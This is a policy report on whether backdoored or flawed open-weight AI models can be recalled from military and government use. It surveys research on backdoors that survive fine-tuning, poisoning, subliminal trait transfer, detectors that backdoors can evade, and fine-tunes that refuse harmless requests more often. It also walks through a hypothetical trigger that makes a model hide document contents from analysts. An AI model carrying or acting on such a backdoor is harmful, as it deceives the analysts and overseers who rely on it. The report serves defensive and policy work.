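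The team still concluded that this training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. Poisoned preference data that had little effect by itself restored the behaviour in models that had once carried the backdoor. An agency that keeps training a model on feedback from daily work, as Palantir proposes, would therefore have to protect that feedback from tampering even if the model had passed its tests.

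In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers planted a bias, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus, which unlike a backdoor needs no trigger. They tested models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, and the two largest kept less than 15%. At the highest dose of poisoned data, fine-tuning cut the largest model's preference from 19 percentage points above normal to 2.6.

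The results may differ because the later training covered different things. Sanderson's team used clean examples that taught models to respond safely to harmful requests, which is the behaviour their backdoor switched off. Later training also has more chances to change a bias that appears whenever a subject comes up than a flaw that needs a rare trigger. Contractors usually fine-tune for a specialised job unrelated to the flaw, so their training is less likely to correct it.

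*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes an experiment close to the contractor's situation. Researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions, then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so both would have passed an acceptance test based on the new task.

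Weaknesses that nobody planted also carry over. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested five fine-tuned versions of each of several base models and found that prompts that defeat a base model's safeguards work better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts developed on unrelated models do. This result lends some support to Khlaaf, West and Whittaker's warning about enemies probing public base models.

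### Traits that pass through training data

A flaw might also reach a model that isn't descended from the faulty one. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. In the original 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a model instructed to be obsessed with cats produced lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes began to favour cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model.

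Developers now routinely use models to write training examples, as EdgeRunner did with military documents. If a trait can pass through those examples, whoever runs a recall would also have to find out which models wrote them, and a record that lists only the base model would not include that information.

Researchers disagree about when traits transfer from one model to another. Cloud's team mostly failed to pass traits between models that started from different random weights, which suggested that only models with a common origin were at risk. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues for this condition and adds that small changes to the data, such as shuffling the numbers, destroy the signal. Two months later, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reported transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training text, size and design.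 It also reported transfer without LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses small adapters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* had attributed the whole effect to LoRA.

The strength of the effect also varies. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new tasks tested, and offers a way to block it without hurting task performance. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the result depended on the trait, the task and the model, and one model, Ministral, showed no transfer. Traits also do not seem to build up over generations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which seven traits mostly decayed or held steady over repeated rounds of training. Many of the traits in these studies are harmless, such as a favourite animal, so the results justify recording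 where training data came from, but hardly justify deleting every model trained on a faulty model's output.

### Flaws that the base model never had

Fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour that was sound in the original model, whether deliberately, as with Defense Llama's reduced refusals, or without anyone intending it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier research which found that training on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety behaviour. Screening the training data for dangerous content does not prevent this, because the examples contain none.

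Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly on some unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterward. The new flaw therefore depends to some extent on the base model, and two contractors who use the same training data on different base models may end up with different problems.

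*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model fine-tuned from it, at spotting malicious commands in PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool. Foundation-Sec broadly inherited Llama's internal process for making this decision. But fine-tuning made its decisions depend more on how the commands were written, which created a weakness that standard evaluation missed.

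The size of the damage is hard to predict from the base model or the purpose of the training. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) tested how well public fine-tuned versions of a small Llama model refused harmful requests. Seven versions ranged from about 14 points worse than the official assistant version to 6 points better. The four versions of a small Qwen model that they tested had a different problem, which was that all of them refused harmless requests more often than the original did, by 20 points on average.

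*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 versions fine-tuned from two base models. Versions trained on the same data with the same settings received different safety scores when only the random seed changed. An agency therefore cannot clear one fine-tuned model by testing another made the same way.

### Finding a flaw in a derived model

Ordinary tests are unlikely to expose an unknown backdoor, so several teams examine the weights instead. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that separates poisoned LoRA adapters from clean ones without running the model. It made no mistakes on test adapters for three model families of 2 to 3 billion weights. The method measures only the changes made by fine-tuning, so it would not detect a backdoor already in the base model.

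Scans are less likely to find a flaw that someone has tried to hide. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovered the trigger from the weights of all 14 small models in one group, but from none of 16 models whose backdoors the researchers had built to evade the scan.

False alarm rates vary just as much. A Microsoft scanner described in *Compositional Threat Analysis* caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Mohammed Tanveer of Microsoft built another scanner on his own and reported in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) that it labelled four of five poisoned models as backdoored. It cleared none of the 17 clean models, marking them and the fifth poisoned model as "suspicious".

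Anyone investigating a fine-tuned open-weight model can download its base model for comparison, as long as the records show which one it was. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) mentions a backdoor detector that relies on the base model's weights and works less well without them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a 7-billion-weight model with a planted sleeper-agent backdoor. The method found phrases close to the trigger, which could help an investigator narrow the search, though none of them set off the backdoor.

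Testing fine-tuned models is often easier in a recall, because someone has already found the fault and can describe it. Staff can then try the known trigger on every derived model. They need to repeat the test, since a weakened backdoor may not activate every time. If it activates on 40% of attempts, six attempts will expose it with a probability of about 95%. If it activates on 8%, ten attempts would miss it 43% of the time, and staff would need about 36 attempts to reach 95%.

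A negative result rules out that behaviour with that trigger, but not related ones. Sanderson found that clean training can leave a dormant backdoor behind, which is a reason to replace the model eventually even if it passes the test.

### Whether one repair can serve many versions

Once a maker has corrected its base model, the most dependable way to fix a fine-tuned version is to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model. This requires the original training data and settings, which a contractor may no longer have.

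Some researchers are trying to make a patch that works on every model built from the same base. Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, compared a Llama assistant's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. They used the difference to calculate a small change to the weights that strengthens safe behaviour, and saved it as an adapter. An operator can add the same adapter to any fine-tuned version of that model and remove it later.

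The patch restored part of what the models had lost in fine-tuning. Averaged over safety, resistance to cyber misuse, willingness to answer harmless questions and general ability, the Llama versions scored 4.2 points below the official assistant, and the patch restored 2.3. It raised their safety score by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 lost in fine-tuning. For the Qwen versions, it closed only about 36% of the overall gap, and safety gains more often came with a drop in general ability or in willingness to answer harmless questions. If an agency had fine-tuned a model to stop refusing military questions, a patch like this might bring the refusals back.

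The method would suit closed networks in other respects. *TRACE* (2026) describes a similar patch that a provider can prepare once and apply to customers' versions without seeing their training data, so the provider would not need access to an agency's secret documents. The patch in *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) is 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for a whole 7-billion-weight model. Staff could carry the patch onto an air-gapped network more easily than a whole model, and reverse the change if it caused trouble.

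However, these patches strengthen a model's general safety behaviour and may not remove a backdoor. Han and Takahashi designed theirs to restore safeguards weakened by fine-tuning, not to remove hidden triggers, and they do not claim that it would withstand a determined attacker. Work on disabling specific backdoors is at an earlier stage. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a trigger changed the language of the reply. It found internal features that distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly. Disabling some features suppressed the behaviour, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so a repair based on the wrong ones would leave the backdoor working.

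A shared patch can therefore spare holders some retraining, but they still need to test it on each derived model. Each model combines inherited and added behaviour differently, so a patch that helps one may make another less useful.

### From research models to military ones

Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 15 billion weights, and several have fewer than 2 billion. They are close in size to models that run on laptops and portable devices, but much smaller than Llama 3.1 70B or Reflection's 500-billion-weight Beam. The results also show no clear trend that could be extended to larger models. Hubinger's team found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, and Hu's team found the same up to 4 billion weights. But planted biases faded more in the larger models, and clean preference training worked equally well on models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights.

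Researchers also prefer to study planted flaws, because they know exactly what to measure, but the fault behind a real recall might be an ordinary mistake, such as Defense Llama's confusion over bomb variants. There appears to be no published test of whether a known fault in Llama, gpt-oss or Nemotron persists in a military model built on it. Agencies could test this by asking the base model and their own version the same questions and comparing their error rates.

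## Who has the right and the means to withdraw a copy

An agency that finds an inherited flaw in its own model can delete that model, but removing the flaw everywhere could require action by up to five parties: the maker, the site that people downloaded the model from, the cloud company that hosts it, the contractor that built a product on it, and the agency that uses the product. Each knows about different copies and has authority over different people and machines. When companies have taken models down at the source, new downloads have become harder, but existing copies have remained.

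### What Meta may do under the Llama licence

Meta knows how it trained Llama and which companies it has named as partners, but it states in its FAQ that it has no access to the tools and services other companies build with Llama. It can take down its own download page, publish a warning and train a corrected version. Any power over other people's copies would have to come from the licence, which users accept when they download or use the model.

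The Llama 3.2 licence lets Meta terminate the agreement only if the user is "in breach of any term or condition". The user must then delete the model and stop using it. A user's rights also end automatically if the user sues, claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe the user's own intellectual property. A backdoor in Meta's model is not a breach by the user, so finding one gives Meta no right to demand deletion. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*, a line-by-line comparison, shows no change in the clauses on termination, warranty and ownership. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) repeats them.

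Users have little claim on Meta either. They take the model "as is" and are "solely responsible" for deciding whether it suits their purpose. The licence also excludes Meta's liability for lost profits and indirect losses. It does not require Meta to tell users about a flaw, fix one or keep supporting an old version.

Only the licensee has a duty to warn. Meta's use policy for Llama 3, which is part of the licence, forbids licensees to hide "any known dangers of your AI system" from its users. If Meta published the details of a backdoor and a contractor kept offering its Llama-based tool without telling the analysts who rely on it, the contractor would breach the policy and Meta could terminate its licence. But Meta would first have to learn that the contractor had the model and had not warned its analysts. A contractor that warns its analysts can keep the tool running without breaking this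 rule.

Meta might try two other ways to withdraw a copy. The first is to revoke its permission for US national-security work, which it gave in an announcement that stated no terms. Because the Llama 3 policy still bans military use, Meta could then call any further military use a breach. Agencies would reply that they had relied on a public promise. The second is to add a ban on the faulty version to the policy. The policy refers to its "most recent copy", which suggests that Meta expects to revise it, but the licence has no clause that binds existing users to later revisions. A court might reject both arguments.

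Even a valid termination of the licence does not delete copies of the model. Meta could sue a private company in California, whose courts have exclusive jurisdiction under the licence. It has less power against a federal agency. US law generally limits a copyright owner to suing the government for money in the Court of Federal Claims, so Meta might win compensation from the Pentagon but not an order to delete a model. The same limit protects contractors that use the work for the government with its authorisation or consent.

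The Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army who built a tool on Llama breached Meta's licence much more clearly. The breach entitled Meta to terminate the licence and demand deletion, but a California court has little practical power over a Chinese military institute.

### The licences of gpt-oss and Nemotron

Other open-weight developers have even fewer rights over copies. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, with a separate usage policy. Apache 2.0 grants a permanent, irrevocable copyright licence. A user who sues over patents in the work loses the patent rights that came with it, but no clause ends the licence if a user breaches a usage policy. Meta also chose Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, its small open model of August 2026, according to Hugging Face (2026), so it has less legal power over that model than over Llama.

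Nvidia uses a newer licence, OpenMDW-1.1, for its recent Nemotron models, including Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which NVIDIA (2026) released on 11 August mainly as a starting point for customisation. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative on behalf of the Linux Foundation, which maintains it, and counted 19 Nvidia models that use it. Users may do what they like with the model, but if they pass it on, they must include the licence and any notices of origin. Their rights end if they voluntarily take part in a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to a lawsuit against them.

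Under the licence, Nvidia cannot end a user's rights on the grounds that the model has a dangerous flaw or that the user misuses it. Even a user who loses those rights has no stated duty to delete the file. The licence also disclaims any promise about the "absence of latent or other defects or errors, whether or not discoverable", and a backdoor that nobody could have found before release would be such a defect.

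| Licence | Example | What ends the user's rights | Duty to delete | Promise that the model works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 4 licences | Llama 3 | Termination by Meta for breach, or the user's own lawsuit over intellectual property | Yes, for the "Llama Materials" | None |
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss | The user's own patent lawsuit, which ends patent rights only | None | None |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | The user's own lawsuit over patents or copyright | None | None |

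Some holders may have Nvidia models under an older agreement, dated 2 April 2026, which makes the user's rights "perpetual" and "irrevocable" (NVIDIA, 2026). The newer license, OpenMDW-1.1, contains neither word. It gives Nvidia no explicit power to revoke, but a cautious agency might still prefer the older text. The older agreement also lets a company that redistributes the model sell its own warranty or support if it protects Nvidia from any resulting claims. An agency that wants someone to be responsible for repairs can therefore buy that commitment from a contractor, but Nvidia doesn't provide one with the download.

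### Whether "delete the Llama Materials" covers a derived model

If Meta had grounds to terminate a contractor's licence and did so, the contractor would have to delete the "Llama Materials". The licence defines these as Meta's Llama and its documentation, "and any portion thereof". It is unclear whether this includes a model the contractor has fine-tuned.

Most of the wording favours the contractor. The deletion clause mentions only the Llama Materials, while the redistribution clause covers the Llama Materials "or any derivative works thereof", which suggests that derivative works are separate. The definition of Llama Materials also refers to weights "distributed by Meta", and Meta never distributed the contractor's version. The contractor owns the derivative works and modifications it makes.

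Meta's best reply relies on the word "portion", because a fine-tuned model keeps most of what the original learned. The contractor's ownership is also "subject to" Meta's ownership of Llama. Termination would end the contractor's permission to use Llama, so running a model built from it might infringe Meta's copyright even if the deletion clause does not apply. The copyright argument works only if copyright protects model weights, and lawyers disagree about whether it does.

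The answer may also depend on how the contractor made its version. If it used LoRA and kept the adapter in a separate file, it would clearly have to delete the original Llama file, and the adapter would be useless without another copy. If it had merged the adapter into the model, it would have one new file and a strong argument for keeping it.

A model trained only on Llama's output contains none of Llama's weights, so the deletion clause probably does not apply to it. The Llama 3 licence forbade using Llama's output to improve other language models, except Llama 3 and models derived from it. Meta dropped that ban in version 3.1. A company that broke the ban could lose its Llama 3 licence and still keep the model it had trained on Llama 3's output.

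On the reading that favours contractors, Meta could make Scale AI delete Llama 3 while Defense Llama stayed in service.

### Download sites and earlier takedowns

A download site may know which accounts downloaded a file, and it can see which uploads their owners have labelled as derived models. It can take a page down under its own rules, but it has no power over copies on other people's computers. When Runway and Stability AI were in dispute over the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face's *Report: Legal issue(s)* marked the page as having disputed intellectual-property rights. The site reserved the right to disable the page while it waited for a formal legal request.

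Meta tried to contain the first LLaMA model when it leaked in 2023. The company had offered the model to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence on 24 February. A week later, someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central host to ask to stop sharing it. Users also put the model on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and on Hugging Face.

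Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) asked GitHub on 20 March to remove llama-dl, a project that Meta accused of hosting its LLaMA model or helping people download it. Meta's agent claimed that most or all of the project's forks (copies made by other users) also infringed, and GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 projects. GitHub could do this because it records which project each fork came from. A similar record for AI models on government networks would make a recall much easier.

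Meta's notice to GitHub did not stop the LLaMA leak because it could not affect BitTorrent, where CyberScoop had found the model easily available through several links. Meta based the notice on the claim that nobody had permission to distribute LLaMA. The licences for later versions allow users to redistribute the model, so Meta could not report someone for infringement if they re-uploaded Llama 3 and followed the licence.

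Stable Diffusion 1.5 was removed from Hugging Face in August 2024. Runway took the page down, according to Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, the description of an archive that offers a "hash-identical" copy of the deleted file. AI safety experts writing in IEEE Spectrum believed this was a response to their questions about models that may have been trained on images of child sexual abuse. Another group uploaded the model again within days. In November 2025 Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* still listed that upload, with a download count of 2.36 million.

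After the removal, a Hugging Face user called dn6 explained that one common program looked up the deleted page for its settings. People who had already saved the page's files could carry on, while others had to point the program to a different copy. Taking down a page can therefore interrupt software that fetches files as it starts, but not software on an air-gapped network, where everything it needs is already stored locally.

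Announcing a removal in advance can lead people to make more copies. In 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-generator sharing site Civitai decided to ban models that imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short period before deleting them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users organised on the chat service Discord and copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face.

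These people wanted to keep the models, whereas most defense contractors would presumably be glad to get rid of a backdoor. A unit that depends on a planning tool might still save a copy if it heard that the tool was about to disappear. Meta gave no safety reason when it withdrew Llama 3.1 70B from its download process, so holders had no cause to delete their copies.

### Cloud hosts

A cloud company has the most power to withdraw Llama where it runs one installation for many customers. It knows which accounts use the model and can replace it or switch it off for all of them at once. Meta notes that hosting companies may add their own terms to Llama's, so customers should check how much notice they would get of such a change.

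The host has less control over a copy that a customer has loaded onto a rented machine, and it cannot see the copy if the customer has encrypted the disk. The rental contract determines whether the host may remove the model. The host could always shut the machine down, but that would also stop everything else the customer runs there. A host is unlikely to shut down a military headquarters' machine over a warning about one file.

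When an agency runs a supplier's software in its own data centre, as IBM's customers can with watsonx, the supplier controls neither the building nor the machines. It can send a corrected version and instructions, but the agency's staff decide when to install it.

### Contractors and agencies

The contractor usually knows most about a derived model. It chose the base model, prepared the training examples and ran the fine-tuning, so it can check whether its version inherited a flaw and build a replacement. It can order its own staff to delete copies, and can order its subcontractors to do the same if their contracts allow it. But once the model is on a classified network, the contractor's engineers need clearances and the agency's permission to access it.

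Contractors also have a financial reason to see a flaw as someone else's responsibility, since they may have to pay for new fine-tuning and testing unless the contract covers such repairs. A contractor may argue that its own training removed the flaw. A company that has closed or lost its contract may have nobody left who can say how the model was made.

An agency can order a model deleted from its own networks and send someone to do it, provided it knows the model is there. Its authority does not extend to other agencies, so the Pentagon can order the Army and the Navy to delete Llama 3 but cannot order the Energy Department to do so. The United States also cannot order Japan or Germany to delete it, although Meta has made Llama available to both governments.

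### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Meta now puts its main effort into a different family of models. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. *Life After Llama* reported that the model came from Meta Superintelligence Labs, then nine months old, and that Meta presented the results as proof that its redesigned architecture worked.

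On 15 October 2026, after releasing the smaller Muse Glimmer, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because others can modify it and run it independently. Mint also names four services that offered the weights and seven companies that ran the model for customers, so a recall would have meant contacting at least 11 companies from the start.

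The move affects fixing flaws in Llama more than finding them. Anyone can still test Llama 3, and several of the experiments on inherited flaws used its 8-billion-weight version. But a much smaller share of new derived models are based on Meta's models than in 2024, so fewer people are likely to find a fault by chance. Meta's policy for Llama 3 still lists four ways to report problems, including a page for issues with the model and a security-bug programme, but it does not commit Meta to acting on reports.

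Only Meta has the complete training data for Llama 3, so only Meta could search it for poisoned documents and retrain the model without them. The Llama 3 licence does not require Meta to do this, and the work would take staff and computing power away from Muse.

Without a repaired Llama 3, holders would have to change models. Switching to a newer Llama of the same size would be convenient, but the replacement could contain the same backdoor if the poisoned documents were in the training data for several Llama versions. Moving to Muse would avoid some of that risk, but a LoRA adapter made for Llama 3 will not fit a Muse model. The contractor would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests, and the agency would have to approve the result.

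Hardware also limits the choice. Muse Spark Open can run on two powerful Mac Studio desktop computers, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, but a patrol with one laptop doesn't have that much hardware. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights, nearly four times as many as the small Llama 3. Compressed to half a byte per weight, it needs about 15 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 4 for the small Llama 3, so some devices that run the small Llama 3 could not run Muse Glimmer.

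### A backdoor in Llama 3

Suppose a university researcher finds a backdoor in Llama 3. The model reports that any document containing a certain string of characters holds nothing of interest. The researcher tells Meta, which confirms the fault in the original weights, and everyone involved then acts promptly and in good faith.

Meta has to decide whether to publish the trigger. Holders need it to test their derived models, but an enemy could put the same string into documents or messages that US analysts are likely to feed to the model. Meta could first tell the Pentagon, its named partners and the cloud companies privately, giving them a few weeks to remove their copies. Holders that Meta does not know about would learn of the trigger only when Meta published it, at the same time as anyone who wants to attack them.

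Meta then takes Llama 3 off its site, publishes the fingerprints of the affected files and starts training a corrected version. Hugging Face removes Meta's page, every upload with a matching fingerprint and every derived model whose owner labelled it correctly. Amazon, Microsoft and the other hosts switch off their shared installations and write to customers who may have loaded their own copies. Scale AI tests Defense Llama with the trigger many times, finds that the backdoor survived and withdraws the model from its Donovan platform with the agencies' help. Lockheed Martin checks which Llama version its text tool uses and replaces the model if necessary. The Pentagon orders its units to scan for the fingerprints, test their derived models and delete the faulty ones.

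These steps would remove the copies with the most users, but others would remain:

| Copies that remain | Why nobody has removed them |
|---|---|
| Files on private disks or shared through BitTorrent | No host can take them down, and the fault gives Meta no right to demand deletion |
| Compressed or converted uploads with missing labels | Their fingerprints differ from the original's, and the download site has no record of their origin |
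| Copies on rented cloud machines whose customers missed the warning | The host may not know that the files are there |
| Derived models whose builders kept no record of the base | The holder does not realise that the warning applies to it |
| Products from a contractor that has closed | Nobody is left to tell the agency that the product contains Llama 3 |
| Copies on laptops and field devices that are out of contact | The order has not arrived |
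| Backups | Staff have deleted the running model but not the saved one |
| Copies held by allied governments | US officials can warn them but cannot order them to act |
| Copies held by hostile forces | They have no reason to delete a model that helps them to practise the attack |

Meta could terminate the licences of holders that knew about the backdoor and hid it from their users. That would not help with most of the copies in the table, because their holders either do not know they have the model or never heard the warning.

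The most serious remaining copies are unrecorded derived models on military and intelligence networks, because analysts may still rely on them after the trigger has become public. The agency that runs the network can look for them without a record of their origin, because models are large files. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or about 4 gigabytes after heavy compression, and a derived model of the same design is about the same size. Staff can search every disk for files of several gigabytes, pick out the models and run the trigger through each one. The search would miss devices that were switched off or disconnected, so staff would have to repeat it as those devices came back.

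## Whether a model run by its maker is easier to withdraw

Finding forgotten copies would take much less time if the government had bought only closed models instead of open-weight ones like Llama, because the makers of closed models know who their customers are. But a maker may not be able to switch off its closed model, though people often assume it can. The largest public test of that assumption is the Pentagon's removal of Claude, Anthropic's closed model, in 2026. It took about seven months, and Anthropic had no technical means to do it itself.

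### The dispute over Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute that followed between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In autumn 2025 they discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

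Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon replied that the law already limits what it may do and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Dario Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

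On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from military systems. The department did so in March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

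The courts disagreed. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled against the government. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had no real basis for fearing sabotage, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to pause the other designation. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

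The same court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and saw no link to Anthropic's public statements. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the Pentagon is allowed to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

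### Seven months to replace one model

In February 2026 Claude was the only AI chatbot available on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*. Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among its uses. Claude was also part of Palantir's Maven. Maven's users fed satellite images and drone footage into Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline.

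Software built around one model usually contains instructions written for that model and relies on answers in a particular form. When engineers replace the model, they have to adapt the instructions and the code that handles the answers, then test the whole system again. Lauren Kahn, a former US defense official now at Georgetown's CSET, told the BBC that the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

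On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer issued instructions for carrying out Hegseth's order, giving the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. Three months after the order, the Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the order |
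|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth order the removal | 0 |
| 1 May | Pentagon announces eight other suppliers for classified networks | 63 |
| 8 June | Tech Times reports that tests of replacements are under way | 101 |
| 27 August | Six-month phase-out ends | 181 |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90% has moved and the rest will follow by the end of the month | 195 |
| 5 October | Pentagon says it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" | 220 |

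The removal therefore took up to 220 days, 39 more than planned. The figure may be a few days lower, since the Pentagon did not say when it stopped using Claude. It cannot be much lower if the BBC's sources are right that staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran.

Michael did not say whether his 90% referred to systems, users or requests. He told Vincent and other reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", so the remaining 10% must have been outside Maven.

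It is also unclear whether the removal was complete. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model. When an interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This answer is narrower than the October statement. There appears to be no public report that anyone outside the department has checked whether the removal was complete.

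### Stopping is faster than replacing

Civilian agencies reacted to the same order within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools at the firewall. Many of these agencies seem to have used Claude as a separate tool that staff opened when needed, so an administrator could block it without rebuilding anything else.

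The Pentagon could presumably have blocked Claude just as quickly if it had discovered a backdoor. It had no such reason to hurry, because the dispute was about contract terms, the model still worked, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order. The 220 days therefore reflect the pace the department could tolerate while replacing a useful model in wartime. In an emergency, commanders would have had to keep using a model they knew was faulty or go weeks or months without one.

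Claude was in some ways easier to remove than a faulty open-weight model would be, because the order named a single supplier that everyone involved had heard of, and officials knew the main systems that used it. If an open-weight model had been built into Maven in the same way, engineers would have had to do the same adaptation and testing, and officials would also have had to search for copies elsewhere. Removing Claude was harder in other ways, because the replacements came from different companies and were not yet running on classified networks when the order came. A corrected version of the same open model might need less adaptation, and an agency that already runs several models, as Michael now wants, could switch sooner.

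The lawsuits may also have slowed the work, although Lin's injunction left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. A recall over a confirmed flaw would probably cause less litigation, because the maker would have little reason to defend the faulty version.

Contractors had trouble even with one well-known supplier, Anthropic. Their trade associations told the California court that members faced a "compliance crisis" over products containing work done with its help. Standard purchasing clauses may now require contractors to find out where they use Anthropic's products on government work, directly or indirectly, and report it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Contractors may also have to stop using the products if the Pentagon tells them to.

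These duties come close to the withdrawal clause that a recall of an open-weight model would need, but here the government invoked them against a company it distrusted. A notice about a flaw in Llama 3 would also depend on contractors' lineage records.

The designation that Lin struck down also had gaps. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers assured the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon and could use it under a general licence to write software for a military system.

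### Closed weights inside classified networks

Michael justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. That fear would be reasonable for a model running on Anthropic's own computers. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company replied that it had no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon had deployed.

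The government did not dispute evidence that Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut down the installed copy of its model after delivering it to the Pentagon or its main contractor, or read what staff type into it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The two disputed bans were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

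The government then dropped its claim about live control and argued that Anthropic might deliver a secretly altered new version. The D.C. Circuit accepted that this possibility was enough under the law before it. Lin, applying a differently worded law, wrote that many other software suppliers could do the same. The Pentagon and the cloud companies also test each new Claude model before the military uses it.

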